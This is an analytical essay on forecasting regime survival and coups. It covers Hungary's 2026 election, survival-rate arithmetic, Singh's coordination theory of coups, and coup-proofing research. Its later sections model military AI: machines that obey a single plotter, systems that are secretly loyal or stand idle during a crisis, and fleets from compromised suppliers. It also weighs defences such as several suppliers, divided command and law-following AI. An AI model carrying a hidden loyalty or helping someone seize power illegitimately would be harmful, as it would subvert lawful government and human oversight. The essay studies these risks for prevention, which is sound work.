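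The election was unequal, but candidates could campaign freely and voters had a genuine choice. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), from the election observers of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes systemic advantages for the ruling party that blurred the line between state and party. Hungarian civic groups found in Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) that publicly funded messaging had let the government campaign continuously.

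Some of Orbán's advantages depended on his popularity. As Végh (2026) points out in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, Fidesz lost within the electoral system it had designed to keep itself in power. That system gives a seat bonus to whichever party comes first, whereas control of state money and friendly media helps only the incumbent. In 2022 Fidesz turned 54% of the vote into 135 seats, or 68% of the total, and in 2026 Tisza turned a slightly smaller share of the vote into 71% of the seats.

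The size of Tisza's victory also mattered, because Fidesz had written many of its policies into laws that only a two-thirds majority (133 seats) can change. With 120 seats, Tisza would have governed but left much of Orbán's system in place. Instead, it moved quickly against Fidesz-era appointees and rules in the courts, the media and the presidency. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report by the pro-democracy campaign group D-Hub, welcomes the change but asks how much latitude Tisza should have and whether it will reform the rules that now favour it.

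Magyar belonged to Orbán's camp until about two years before the vote. Review of Democracy's *Beating Orbán from the Inside* (2026) argues that successful challengers to electoral autocracies often come from within the regime. If so, elections can give disaffected allies an alternative to a coup.

Hungary is one case, so it should change a base rate only slightly. In Hern and Jacob's data, autocratizing incumbents lost 8 of 51 elections held in autocracies. Adding Hungary makes it 9 of 52, which raises the rate from 16% to 17%. If elections are held every four years, a 17% risk of defeat at each one is about 4.6% a year, close to the overall failure rate of autocratic regimes. Advantages built up over years make defeat less likely, but the remaining risk adds up over several elections.

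European Pravda's *What led Orbán to the defeat and why autocracies are fragile* (2026) compares Hungary with Poland, where the Law and Justice party lost power in 2023. Both governments accepted defeat. In Venezuela, by contrast, the authorities declared Nicolás Maduro re-elected in July 2024 although tally sheets collected by the opposition showed that he had lost heavily. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both the chance that an incumbent loses the vote and the chance that a losing incumbent leaves office.

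### Lasting 10, 30 or 100 years

At a constant yearly failure rate q, a regime's chance of lasting t years is (1 − q)^t, the same formula as for years without a democratic breakdown. Where a source gives only a median lifespan of m years, the yearly rate is 1 − 0.5^(1/m), so a median of 14 years implies a rate of 4.8%. The table applies these formulas to the figures from Geddes and colleagues. The dominant-party row is the roughest because its 23-year lifespan is approximate.

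| Regimes | Failure rate per year | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 13% | 25% | 1.5% | about 1 in a million |
| Military and personalist combined | 8.3% | 42% | 7% | 0.02% |
| All autocracies | 4.8% | 61% | 23% | 0.7% |
| Dominant-party | 3% | 74% | 40% | 5% |
| Monarchies | 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% |

If a small group seizes power, a reasonable first estimate of h over ten years is 25–42%. For a single military ruler, the estimate is 11–17%, before allowing for natural death.

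The 100-year column is much less reliable, because the failure rate may not stay constant. Suppose half of regimes fail at 13% a year and half at 2%. The average rate at the start is 7.5%, and if that rate stayed constant, 0.04% of the regimes would last a century. But as with democracies, the more fragile regimes fail early, so 6.6% survive, about 160 times as many. Small differences between regimes that hardly affect a ten-year forecast can therefore largely determine a hundred-year forecast.

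The records are also too short to show what happens to very old regimes. The data from Geddes and colleagues cover 65 years, so no regime founded in that period could have reached 100 years within the data. Communist rule in China is 77 years old. Two estimates of its chance of lasting another century differ widely, and the records can't be used to tell which is closer. The dominant-party rate gives 5%. Laplace's rule, using only the regime's 77 years without a failure, gives 78/178, or 44%.

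Claims of permanence need far more evidence. For a regime to have a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years, its failure rate would have to be about 0.001% a year. Most of the autocracies in the dataset fell, but even if none had fallen in the 4,587 country-years it covers, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.065% a year by the rule of three. At that rate, a regime would have only a 52% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

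## Coups as coordination problems, with and without soldiers

About half of coup attempts succeed. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that the outcome depends on what soldiers expect one another to do. Most want to be on the winning side, and few want to kill fellow soldiers. A coup therefore succeeds when the officers who could stop it come to believe it will.

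Singh drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and about 300 hours of interviews with coup participants in Ghana. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which everyone has a reason to do what they expect the others to do.

### When an officer switches sides

Suppose two commanders must each back either the government or the plotters without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented payoffs for a commander who prefers the government. If the two back different sides, they have to fight each other, which is the worst result for both.

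| | Other commander backs the government | Other commander backs the plotters |
|---|---|---|
| She backs the government | 10 | −20 |
| She backs the plotters | −20 | 6 |

This game has two stable outcomes. If both commanders back the government, switching alone would lower a commander's payoff from 10 to −20. If both back the plotters, resisting alone would lower it from 6 to −20. An army whose officers all prefer the government can therefore end up obeying the plotters.

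Let p be the chance, in her judgement, that the other commander backs the plotters. She does better by joining them if

6p − 20(1 − p) > 10(1 − p) − 20p

which gives p > 30/56, or about 54%.

A commander with the opposite preference (10 under the plotters, 6 under the government) switches at 26/56, or about 46%. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh uses a game of this kind, in which the players disagree about which outcome is best but would both rather agree than clash.

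These two commanders have opposite politics, but their switching points differ by only seven percentage points. If a clash were worth 0 instead of −20, the switching points would be 62.5% and 37.5%. The more officers fear a fight, the less their politics affect what they do. This fits Singh's evidence from Ghana, where most officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he describes officers who backed the likely winner, against their own preference, to spare the country a civil war.

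Past coups also affect p. Officers find it easier to believe that a coup will succeed if the last one did, which is how Singh explains the coup trap. Beth Rabinowitz, reviewing Singh's work for The Strategy Bridge, doubts that failed coups make officers expect failure in the same way, because officers may blame those failures on the plotters' incompetence.

### How plotters create the expectation

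Plotters have to raise p above the switching point in many barracks at once, which Singh calls "making a fact". To do it, they seize the main broadcaster, shut down the other stations and announce that they have already won. A national broadcast works better than private messages because each officer who hears it knows that the others have heard it too.

The announcement also has to be believable. Singh told On the Media in 2016 that a general who shows his face is more convincing, because few people would take that risk without expecting to win. Holding parliament buildings and airports matters for a similar reason. A parliament building has little tactical value, but holding it shows that nobody has stopped the plotters.

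Another tactic in Singh's book is to call the top commanders to a meeting. As Davidson described it to Filan, the plotters announce that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, though some have only been vague. If nobody objects, each commander takes the silence of the others as consent.

Governments can use the same methods. Singh credits the defeat of Spain's 1981 coup to King Juan Carlos's television address, given in military uniform. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) summarizes Singh's account of how they lost. Yeltsin's side spread claims that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

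### Rank and success

Singh sorts coups by the rank of their leaders. Those from the top usually involve generals, those from the middle involve majors to colonels, and those from the bottom involve captains and below. Of the 471 attempts he studied, 197 came from the middle or bottom. He found that the chance of success rises with rank. He attributes this to influence, because generals can use their connections and authority to make a coup look settled. Majors and colonels are less able to do this, even though they directly command the fighting units.

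*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021) tested a similar idea on 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. It divided plotters by whether they belonged to the political elite, whatever their rank. Officers inside the elite succeeded in 76.4% of attempts, and those outside it in 29%. For a forecaster who knows whether the likely plotters belong to the elite, these figures are a better prior than the overall success rate of one half.

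The gap does not prove that expectations decide coups. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, points out that senior officers may also command more force. Capozza (2026) offers another possible explanation in *When Coups Win*, which models plotters as acting as soon as their prospects justify the risk. In this model, the success rate measures how much risk plotters accept. A captain with little to lose might try with a 30% chance of success, while a comfortable general might wait for 75%. Capozza adds that success is most common among the plotters with the least firepower, which is hard to explain by force alone.

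The theory helps explain why Ghana's coup attempt of April 1967 got as far as it did, but not why it failed. A lieutenant led about 120 soldiers into the capital and took control of the radio station. Singh argues that the resulting confusion, or "fog of coup", discouraged senior officers from resisting and brought the plotters close to success. But mid-ranking officers loyal to the government then confronted and arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz concludes that these officers' loyalty mattered more than the plotters' broadcast.

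Junior officers sometimes win, as Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings did in Ghana in June 1979. Rabinowitz and Orbach question Singh's choice of cases. Rabinowitz objects that one of them, a 1975 purge by Ghana's military ruler, was not a coup, and that Singh leaves out several failed attempts against Rawlings's later junta. Orbach asks whether the cases reflect conditions specific to Ghana, since seven of the eight that Singh details are Ghanaian.

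### Force, popularity and grievance

The main rival theory, set out in Edward Luttwak's 1968 handbook *Coup d'État*, treats a coup as a small battle won by the side with better planning, speed and secrecy. Later evidence gives it some support. In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) estimated from 387 coup attempts that plotters who captured the country's leader had an 84% chance of success, compared with 25% for those who did not. But a leader's capture is also strong evidence that the government has lost, so Singh's theory predicts the same result. Well-organized plotters are probably also better at capturing leaders, so capture itself may account for only part of the difference.

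Fear of bloodshed does not always prevent it. De Bruin (2019) reports in *Will there be blood?* that just under half of coup attempts involve deaths. Singh regards violence as a sign of weakness, because plotters whom everyone expects to win rarely need to shoot. This is plausible, but it means that many plotters attack before they have convinced others that they will win.

Singh says there is no evidence that public opinion affects coups, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), and he rejects the view that a coup is a kind of election in which the more popular side wins. A reviewer for Good Authority had predicted that Lesotho was safe from coups because its citizens rejected military rule, but conceded after an exchange with Singh that this was wrong. In the earlier formula, popularity probably affects h, the chance of holding power, more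 than s, the chance of seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was dissatisfied with it.

Grievances explain why officers attempt coups better than they explain why coups succeed, and even for attempts, officers' own accounts of their motives are unreliable. Some of the officers Singh interviewed convincingly said they had acted because of an elected leader's undemocratic conduct, but he then learned that they had begun plotting years earlier, in very different circumstances.

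Orbach argues that Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while he lived. The plot collapsed once it was clear he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, some senior generals sympathized with a rebellion by junior officers until Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to crush it. The game can represent such cases. If serving the plotters is worth less to a commander than −20, she has no switching point and will fight them even if she expects everyone else to join. Singh's theory applies to officers who are willing to serve either side.

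In Turkey's failed coup of July 2016, the plotters seized the state broadcaster, TRT, but made a newsreader read an anonymous statement. They left the private channel CNN Türk on air long enough for President Erdoğan to appear on it by video call. Crowds surrounded the tanks. The Japan Times (2016) quotes a Turkish professor who said that people ignored the TRT statement and got their information from social media.

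Tucker (2016) predicted in *Tweeting Turkey* that social media would at first make more coups fail, then deter weak plotters, leaving fewer attempts that were each more likely to succeed. Since 2020, 12 of 21 attempts have succeeded, which fits the later stage of this prediction, but the record is too short to test it. Seizing the broadcaster can still work. In Burkina Faso in January 2022, the ruling party called for resistance on social media after soldiers had taken the national television station, but the public largely ignored the call, according to The Conversation.

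### Machines that obey one person

All these theories assume that people lead the armed units. Davidson and colleagues consider robots and drones that could fully replace soldiers and obey a single general or head of state. Such a unit would have no switching point, because it would join that person's coup whatever anyone else did.

Suppose a share m of all units obeys the plotter, and every officer knows it. Let b be the probability that a unit led by humans joins the coup. The chance that a unit picked at random backs the plotter is then

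p = m + (1 − m) × b

The commander who prefers the government still switches when p passes 54%. The table shows how confident she must be that other human-led units will join.

| Share of units that obey the plotter | Required chance that a human-led unit joins |
|---|---|
| 0% | 54% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 54% or more | 0% |

Once machines make up more than 54% of units, loyalty to the government is no longer a stable outcome, because the commander joins the coup even if she expects every other human to resist. If machines make up only 10%, the plotter has almost as much persuading to do as with no machines.

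Machines also make a plot harder to detect, which the formula leaves out. A plotter who needs fewer people has fewer who might talk. But if the machines' loyalty is secret, it cannot influence other officers until the machines act.

Heads of state may not need secrecy. Davidson told Filan that American soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect one another to be, which makes it very hard for a president to recruit them for a self-coup. He thinks current law might allow the military to program robots to follow the president's orders without a similar loyalty to the constitution. A country could then lose this safeguard even if nobody had planned a self-coup.

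### Ten per cent loyal and ninety per cent idle

Davidson also makes the stronger claim that it would be enough for a coup if 10% of AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. He reasons from human coups, in which a tenth of an army can win if the rest believe that everyone else has accepted the new leader.

Matthews describes a partial precedent from the Dominican Republic. In April 1965, about 1,000 army plotters arrested the country's leader, Donald Reid Cabral, while most of the armed forces stood by. But other officers soon attacked the plotters, and the country fell into civil war.

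The claim depends heavily on what "90%" means. If nobody resists, the plotter's loyal 10% are the only active force. If one in ten of the supposedly idle units resists, the plotter's 10% faces 9%, which is nearly an even fight. If two in ten resist, the plotter is outnumbered almost two to one. Police and human-led units also count. In Ghana in 1967, a few determined officers were enough to end the coup even though most of the army was passive.

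Machines could be much more reliably passive than soldiers. People who waver tend to pick a side, and in Capozza's model they do so early because the winners purge the losers. A machine programmed to stay idle in a crisis has no purge to fear, and it stays idle until someone with authority changes its instructions. During a coup, the two sides disagree about who has that authority. Plotters who know in advance that the machines will stay idle also don't need to bluff.

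Davidson's claim is therefore plausible for a military made up almost entirely of machines that stand idle in a crisis. It is much less plausible for a force that mixes soldiers and machines, or for a country with armed police and regional governments that can act on their own.

Machines that stay idle can also stop a coup. In South Korea in 2024, President Yoon needed soldiers to clear the National Assembly, and those who stalled helped to defeat him. A rule that machines stay idle during a coup works well against a leader who controls no other armed units, but it removes much of the opposition to one who already does.

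### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Davidson and colleagues recommend that military AI follow the law, which could make its refusal firmer than a soldier's in one respect. An officer who plans to refuse may give in when she hears on the radio that everyone else has joined the coup, but the same announcement would not change the behaviour of a machine that refuses regardless of what others do.

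Machines could also actively defend the lawful government instead of only refusing to join a coup. If they did, and made up more than 46% of units, the commander in the example would never join the plotters, even if she expected every other human to join. But the machines would then have to decide which government was lawful and use force on that basis, which is a dangerous power to give them.

The law is also unclear in some of the most important cases. A general who arrests a president is plainly breaking the law, but when Tunisia's President Saied claimed emergency powers under the constitution, no court existed that could rule on his claim. Davidson and colleagues describe an AI system trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction about which comes first. Such a system might refuse to help a general seize power but still help a president do so.

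Soldiers who receive an illegal order each decide whether to obey, but machines that run the same software may share the same flaw or hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, though whether this helps depends on what the other suppliers' machines do when one supplier's are compromised.

Suppose ten suppliers each provide a fleet of machines, and each fleet has an independent 1% chance of obeying a plotter. If the plotter needs six fleets, the risk is about 1 in 5 billion. If one fleet is enough because the other nine stand idle, the risk is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single supplier. These numbers are invented, and real suppliers would share some weaknesses. Still, buying from several suppliers protects against a coup only if the uncompromised machines, or people, can intervene.

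### The people behind the machines

Machines need people to authorize their missions, arm and charge them, repair them and update their software. Each of these people must choose, as a commander does in a coup, whether to cooperate or refuse. A technician who expects colleagues to refuse has good reason to refuse too, so a plotter has to persuade them all that the coup has already succeeded. Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has staged a coup, and he attributes this partly to the need for soldiers to operate the weapons.

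How much these people could do depends on timing. Those who hold the access codes can stop a coup before it starts. Repair crews have much less power over a fleet that is already armed and charged, because the plotter may control the capital before their refusal to work takes effect. They are therefore more likely to shorten a plotter's rule than to prevent the seizure of power.

Human helpers would also have less to gain than they did in past coups. Davidson and colleagues warn that a ruler could later replace even loyal supporters with AI. If the commander in the example foresees this and the value she puts on serving the plotters falls from 6 to −10, her switching point rises from 54% to 75%. AI therefore reduces a plotter's need for human help, but also gives people a reason to refuse it while he still needs it. A later section considers what happens if AI can do the remaining jobs as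 well.

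## Coup-proofing and its record

Coup-proofing means the measures a ruler takes to make a military takeover harder to organize or win. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this. Quinlivan counts fifteen successful coups in Syria between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad took power there in November 1970, and no later coup removed him or his son Bashar.

### The main methods

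The simplest method is to give sensitive posts to people with a special loyalty to the ruler, such as relatives or members of his tribe or sect. The size of this group limits how many posts it can fill. The Assads belonged to Syria's Alawite minority, about 12% of the population when Quinlivan wrote. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them per 1,000 Syrians. The United States had slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000 people, but governments facing internal conflict have needed as many as 20. A ruler with a small following therefore has to recruit most of his army from people he does not fully trust.

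A ruler can protect himself from the regular army with a parallel one that reports to him rather than to the defence ministry. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. The parallel force must be able to stop disloyal units near the capital, though not to win a civil war, so Quinlivan thinks it needs heavy weapons. Saudi Arabia recruited its National Guard from loyal tribes and stationed much of it between the capital and the regular army, which guarded the borders.

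A parallel force can also threaten the ruler it protects. When Assad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that his brother Rifaat, who commanded the largest force in Damascus, meant to replace him. Assad brought other elite units into the city, and the two sides faced each other for weeks before Rifaat backed down. Intelligence chiefs pose a similar danger. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, then the Iraqi regime's only security chief, nearly overthrew the government. Iraq later had several agencies with overlapping duties, which watched the army and one another.

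Rulers also move commanders between posts before they can build a following, restrict joint training, and purge officers they distrust. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, distinguishes these methods, which make officers less able to stage a coup, from material rewards, which make them less willing. Better pay and equipment may satisfy an army, but they can also make it more capable of staging a coup.

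Quinlivan also includes training regular officers well as a method of coup-proofing, though it sounds counterproductive. A skilled officer understands how much force he would need against the parallel army, so he tries to recruit more units, and every recruit might betray him. If each conspirator had an independent 2% chance of exposing the plot, a plot of ten people would have an 82% chance of staying secret, and a plot of fifty would have a 36% chance.

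### Does it prevent coups?

In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), the political scientist Erica De Bruin describes her data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), she found that counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed but no less frequent, and that creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt the following year.

Her sixteen case studies, twelve of them failed coups, suggest that rival forces defeat coups mainly by resisting them, and less by making a plot harder to coordinate. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, members of these forces resist because they fear that a junta would demote or disband them.

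A ruler who creates a new force is therefore betting that the fall in the success rate, s, will outweigh any rise in the number of attempts, a. If the new force cuts the success rate from 50% to 35%, attempts would have to rise by more than 43% before successful coups became more common.

Other studies disagree about both effects. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) used worldwide data for 1961–2000. The table also includes a 2015 study by Tobias Böhmelt and Ulrich Pilster, which Sudduth summarizes.

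| Study | Measure of counterbalancing | Coup attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | Size of paramilitary forces relative to the army | Fewer | Lower |
| Powell | Number of effective military organizations | No effect | No effect |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Degree of counterbalancing | Fewest at middle levels | No relationship |
| De Bruin | Forces outside military command | No fewer, and more just after a new force appears | Lower |

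Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Earlier researchers mostly relied on an annual handbook of the world's armed forces, whereas De Bruin checked which forces were independent of the military's command. Her measure is closer to what the theory requires. Powell found that material rewards deterred coup attempts, but Sudduth notes that better-funded armies were also more likely to stage successful coups.

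Cause and effect are hard to separate too. A ruler who expects a coup has a reason to create a new force, so coup attempts might follow the creation of new forces even if the forces did not cause them. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin could not rule this out. She found more attempts after rulers created militias or intelligence services, but no statistically significant increase after they created presidential guards or militarized police.

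The timing of purges creates the opposite bias. In *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, Sudduth found that dictators tend to remove rivals when those rivals are temporarily too weak to stage a coup, rather than when the danger is greatest. In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, Kyzym (2025) similarly found that dictators moderately increased counterbalancing after failed coups. If rulers act when they are already fairly safe, there may be few coups in the following years whether or not the measures work.

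Coup-proofed rulers can also stay in office long enough for small yearly risks to add up. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that coups became less frequent but argued that long-serving rulers still ran a high risk of falling to one. Both can be true, because a ruler who faces a 1% risk each year for thirty years has a 26% chance of falling to a coup, about the same as one who faces a 6% risk each year for five years (27%). For a forecast about the next year, the ruler with the 1% risk is much safer.

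The best method may also depend on who is plotting. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different motives and opportunities, so rulers need different strategies against each group. Together, these studies support lowering s for a country with strong, independent rival forces, but they give much less reason to lower a.

### Weaker armies and more rebellions

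Coup-proofing weakens an army for the same reasons that it hinders a plot. Units that never train together will struggle to coordinate an attack on an enemy, just as they would an attack on the palace. In the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt gave its new Soviet tanks to the brigades that led the fighting. Syria gave most of its new tanks to units near the capital or in reserve, so its first assault relied on older ones. According to Quinlivan, the Republican Guard then seems to have lost many of the new tanks in an isolated attack by two battalions.

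Broader studies also link coup-proofing to poor performance in war. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, found that the more a country coup-proofed relative to its opponent, the worse it fought. Narang and Talmadge, in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, found that coup-proofing regimes were substantially less likely to win wars between states, after accounting for regime type and material strength.

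Iraq allows a comparison within one country. Caitlin Talmadge's study of the Iran–Iraq War, which Sudduth summarizes, found that Saddam Hussein relaxed his controls on the army once he feared he might lose power if Iraq was defeated. He promoted officers on merit and let commanders communicate and train together, and the army's performance improved rapidly in 1987–88. He also expanded the Republican Guard to 28 brigades, too many to staff from his inner circle, so it recruited from other communities.

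Coup-proofing can also make civil war more likely. Philip Roessler's 2011 study of sub-Saharan Africa found that excluding an ethnic group from government made the group less able to carry out a successful coup but more likely to rebel. Sudduth explains that former insiders can use their experience to organize a rebellion, and the government loses the local allies who kept it informed. In a later study of 49 African countries from 1970 to 2000, Powell found that counterbalancing made civil war more likely to start.

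Powell (2017) argued that the effect depends on how much the ruler fears a coup, because a frightened ruler is reluctant to send his best troops away from the capital. *Capital gains* (2026) argues that counterbalancing changes how much an army's effectiveness depends on its distance from the capital. Purges may sometimes reduce the risk of civil war rather than raise it. Sudduth and a co-author found that in autocracies that had already had a civil war, military purges made another less likely, perhaps because they showed that the regime was strong.

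Coup-proofing weakens armies, which has limited how far rulers take it. A ruler who fears his officers more than a foreign army can accept a weak military, but one who faces invasion or a serious rebellion needs competent officers who can work together. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that leaders compensate for weakened armies by forming alliances or seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

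### Protecting a ruler or a constitution

Most of this evidence concerns rulers protecting themselves from their own armies. De Bruin told Duck of Minerva that her book was about traditional military coups, not self-coups. The difference matters because a guard that answers only to the president could defeat a general's coup and later help the president close the legislature.

Suppose a country has one coup attempt and one self-coup attempt per century, each with an even chance of success. The combined risk of an unconstitutional seizure of power is 1% a year. If a new presidential guard lowers the success rate of coups to 25% but raises that of self-coups to 80%, the president is safer from the army, but the combined risk rises to 1.05%.

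Protecting a constitution requires some people with real power to answer to someone other than the president. Syria's rival forces all ultimately served Assad, so they did not offer this protection. Dividing armed force between independent authorities might offer it, but the studies of counterbalancing do not test whether such a division prevents self-coups. The fact that a president has several security forces is not a reason to lower the estimate of a country's self-coup risk.

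### What carries over to automated forces

Davidson and colleagues recommend buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Both measures resemble counterbalancing. Having several suppliers does little against a president who commands all the military AI, whereas dividing command limits the president as well as the generals.

Divided command would also preserve the motive that De Bruin identified in human forces, because rival commanders have careers to protect and would control some of the drones. Using a second supplier would not by itself preserve that motive, since drones have no careers.

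Dividing command would probably reduce military effectiveness, as it has in human armies. Machines might limit the loss by sharing information quickly between commands, but a shared network could also give a plotter a single target.

The finding that new forces may provoke coups could also apply while armies are automating. Officers who expect machines to replace their units have a motive to attempt a coup while they still command troops. The evidence is uncertain even for human forces, so this justifies only a modest increase in the estimated rate of coup attempts during the changeover.

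Mechanization, an earlier change in military technology, offers a partial parallel. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) compares countries by their number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground soldiers from 1979 to 2019. The predicted chance of a coup attempt in a given year was 3.5% at a low level of mechanization and 1.8% at a level that only a quarter of the sample exceeded. The comparison accounts for income, regime type and military spending, but other differences between armies may explain part of the gap.

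Choulis and colleagues think that officers hesitate to attempt a coup with tanks because failure could mean a very destructive fight within the army. Tanks are also easy to see and block on their way into a city. These deterrents may not apply to autonomous weapons, since a plotter could risk fewer soldiers' lives and small drones could fly over a roadblock. Mechanization is therefore weak evidence that automation would make coups rarer.

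AI would change coup-proofing most if it ended the trade-off between loyalty and competence. By Quinlivan's arithmetic, a community needs more than 70,000 members to supply 10,000 young men for a division, even if every young man serves. A ruler with reliable military AI could copy the AI instead of relying on a large loyal community. He could also let units train together and choose the most capable commanders without giving any officer a personal following. Military weakness would then not push him to relax his controls, as it did Saddam.

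A ruler with an automated army would still have to know whom the machines obeyed. If a supplier or technician could secretly program them to obey someone else, he would have the same problem Hafez al-Assad had with his brother Rifaat, and might divide his forces again. The risk of rebellion could also remain, because excluded groups would still have grievances. Choulis and colleagues cite research in which more mechanized armies did worse against insurgents. But AI surveillance might replace the local informants a regime loses when it excludes a group, so the risk of rebellion would also restrain the ruler less.

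## Wars, economic crises and new technology as conditions that raise the risk

A base rate averages over calm and dangerous years. A forecaster who knows that a country has just lost a war or entered a deep recession has reason to depart from that average, but must decide how far. Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups, so a forecaster can find support for almost any adjustment.

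### Which causes survive testing

*When to Expect a Coup D’État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) tested 66 proposed causes of coups from 42 earlier studies. Those studies rarely used the same control variables, and a researcher who can choose the controls freely can often make a favoured cause look important.

Their method, extreme bounds analysis, takes away that freedom by trying a very large number of combinations. They used monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Every regression included seven standard variables: income per person, the previous year's growth, democracy, any earlier coup, and three terms for the time since the last one. To test another factor, such as strikes, they added it to the seven along with every possible set of up to three of the other 58 factors. The number of such sets is

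1 + 58 + 1,653 + 30,856 = 32,568

There were about that many regressions for each factor, and a second round with different controls brought the total to more than three million. A factor counted as robust if more than 90% of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on one side of zero.

The first round compared countries within the same region, and the second compared each country with itself at other times. These conditions went with more coup attempts in both rounds:

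- slow economic growth
- government crises and purges
- political instability and state repression
- insecure property rights
- few democracies in the region
- slow population growth, which surprised the researchers

An earlier coup and general strikes passed only the first round, while civil war, riots, a small population and a long-lived regime passed only the second. Government crises were the only factor to meet a stricter 95% standard in both rounds.

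Income per person, democracy and every measure of the armed forces, including coup-proofing, failed this severe test. Gassebner and colleagues stress that failing it does not show that a factor has no effect. The result for income covers coups against both democracies and dictators, and wealth seems to protect dictators less.

Passing the test does not show that a factor causes coups either. Government crises are the clearest example, because a yearly count of crises can include one that began after that year's coup.

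### Economic crises

Slow growth passed both rounds, but estimates of its effect differ enormously. The first-round estimate from Gassebner and colleagues implies that a fall of seven percentage points in growth raises the chance of a coup attempt over the next year by

0.0148 × 0.07 × 12 = 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. Against the long-run rate of about 4 attempts per 100 country-years, that is an increase of roughly 30%.

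In *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups*, Kim (2016) argued that standard estimates of how much falling growth raises coup risk are too low because growth figures for poor countries are unreliable. The four standard sources he compared often disagree, and random errors in measuring a cause make its effect look smaller. He therefore used rainfall and temperature to isolate the part of growth that depends on the weather, a technique called instrumental variables. Writing for Good Authority, he reported that a drop in growth of six to eight percentage points raised the chance of a coup attempt by 9 to 11 percentage points, compared with 0.08 to 0.6 points under the ordinary method.

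The larger figures depend on the assumption that weather affects coups only through growth, but a drought might also provoke a coup by raising food prices or driving farmers into the capital. Disputed findings on civil conflict are another reason for caution. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall in 41 African countries and found that a five-percentage-point drop in growth raised the likelihood of conflict the following year by half. Ciccone (2011), in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, disputed that interpretation and found no link between rainfall and conflict in newer data.

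Other evidence supports the direction of Kim's result, if not its size. In *Economic growth and political survival*, Burke (2011) studied 160 countries using export prices and trading partners' incomes as well as the weather, and found that faster growth made leaders less likely to lose office, whether by coups or by regular means.

Kim also found that changes in growth driven by oil prices had little effect on coups, and these changes tend to last. He suggests that temporary and lasting slumps both weaken the government, but a lasting one also reduces what plotters would gain by seizing power.

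Forecasters also need to use growth from before the coup. Aya and Tucker (2026), in *Political Fragility*, estimate that coups cut growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year, so comparing coups with same-year growth would exaggerate how much a recession raises the risk of a coup.

Weak economic growth is a stronger warning sign of a coup in some countries than in others. *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), studied 192 countries from 1970 to 2019. Growth was on average more than one percentage point lower in the year before a coup than in quiet periods, and about two points lower in low-income countries. In the paper's machine-learning model, weak growth raised predicted coup risk most where incomes were low, inequality was high or a coup had happened recently. It hardly mattered in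 countries with strong institutions and higher incomes. High inflation made the effect of weak growth worse. The researchers do not present these predictive patterns as causal.

In rich democracies, the danger after an economic crisis may instead be that voters turn to parties hostile to the existing system. *Going to extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) covers elections in 20 advanced economies from 1870 to 2014. In the five years after a systemic banking crisis, far-right parties' vote share rose by about 30%, equivalent to a rise from 10% to 13% of the vote. The far left did not gain as much. Ordinary recessions and severe slumps without a banking crisis had little or no such effect.

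Funke and colleagues reported in a 2015 summary that government majorities also shrank after financial crises, and that strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations more than doubled. Most of the political effects had faded within ten years.

The study by Funke and colleagues is good evidence that financial crises weaken established parties, but it does not measure how often leaders then dismantle democracy. A larger far-right vote need not lead to that outcome, because the study's far-right category includes right-wing populist parties that have dropped openly anti-democratic positions, and most parties that gain a few percentage points never govern.

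### War

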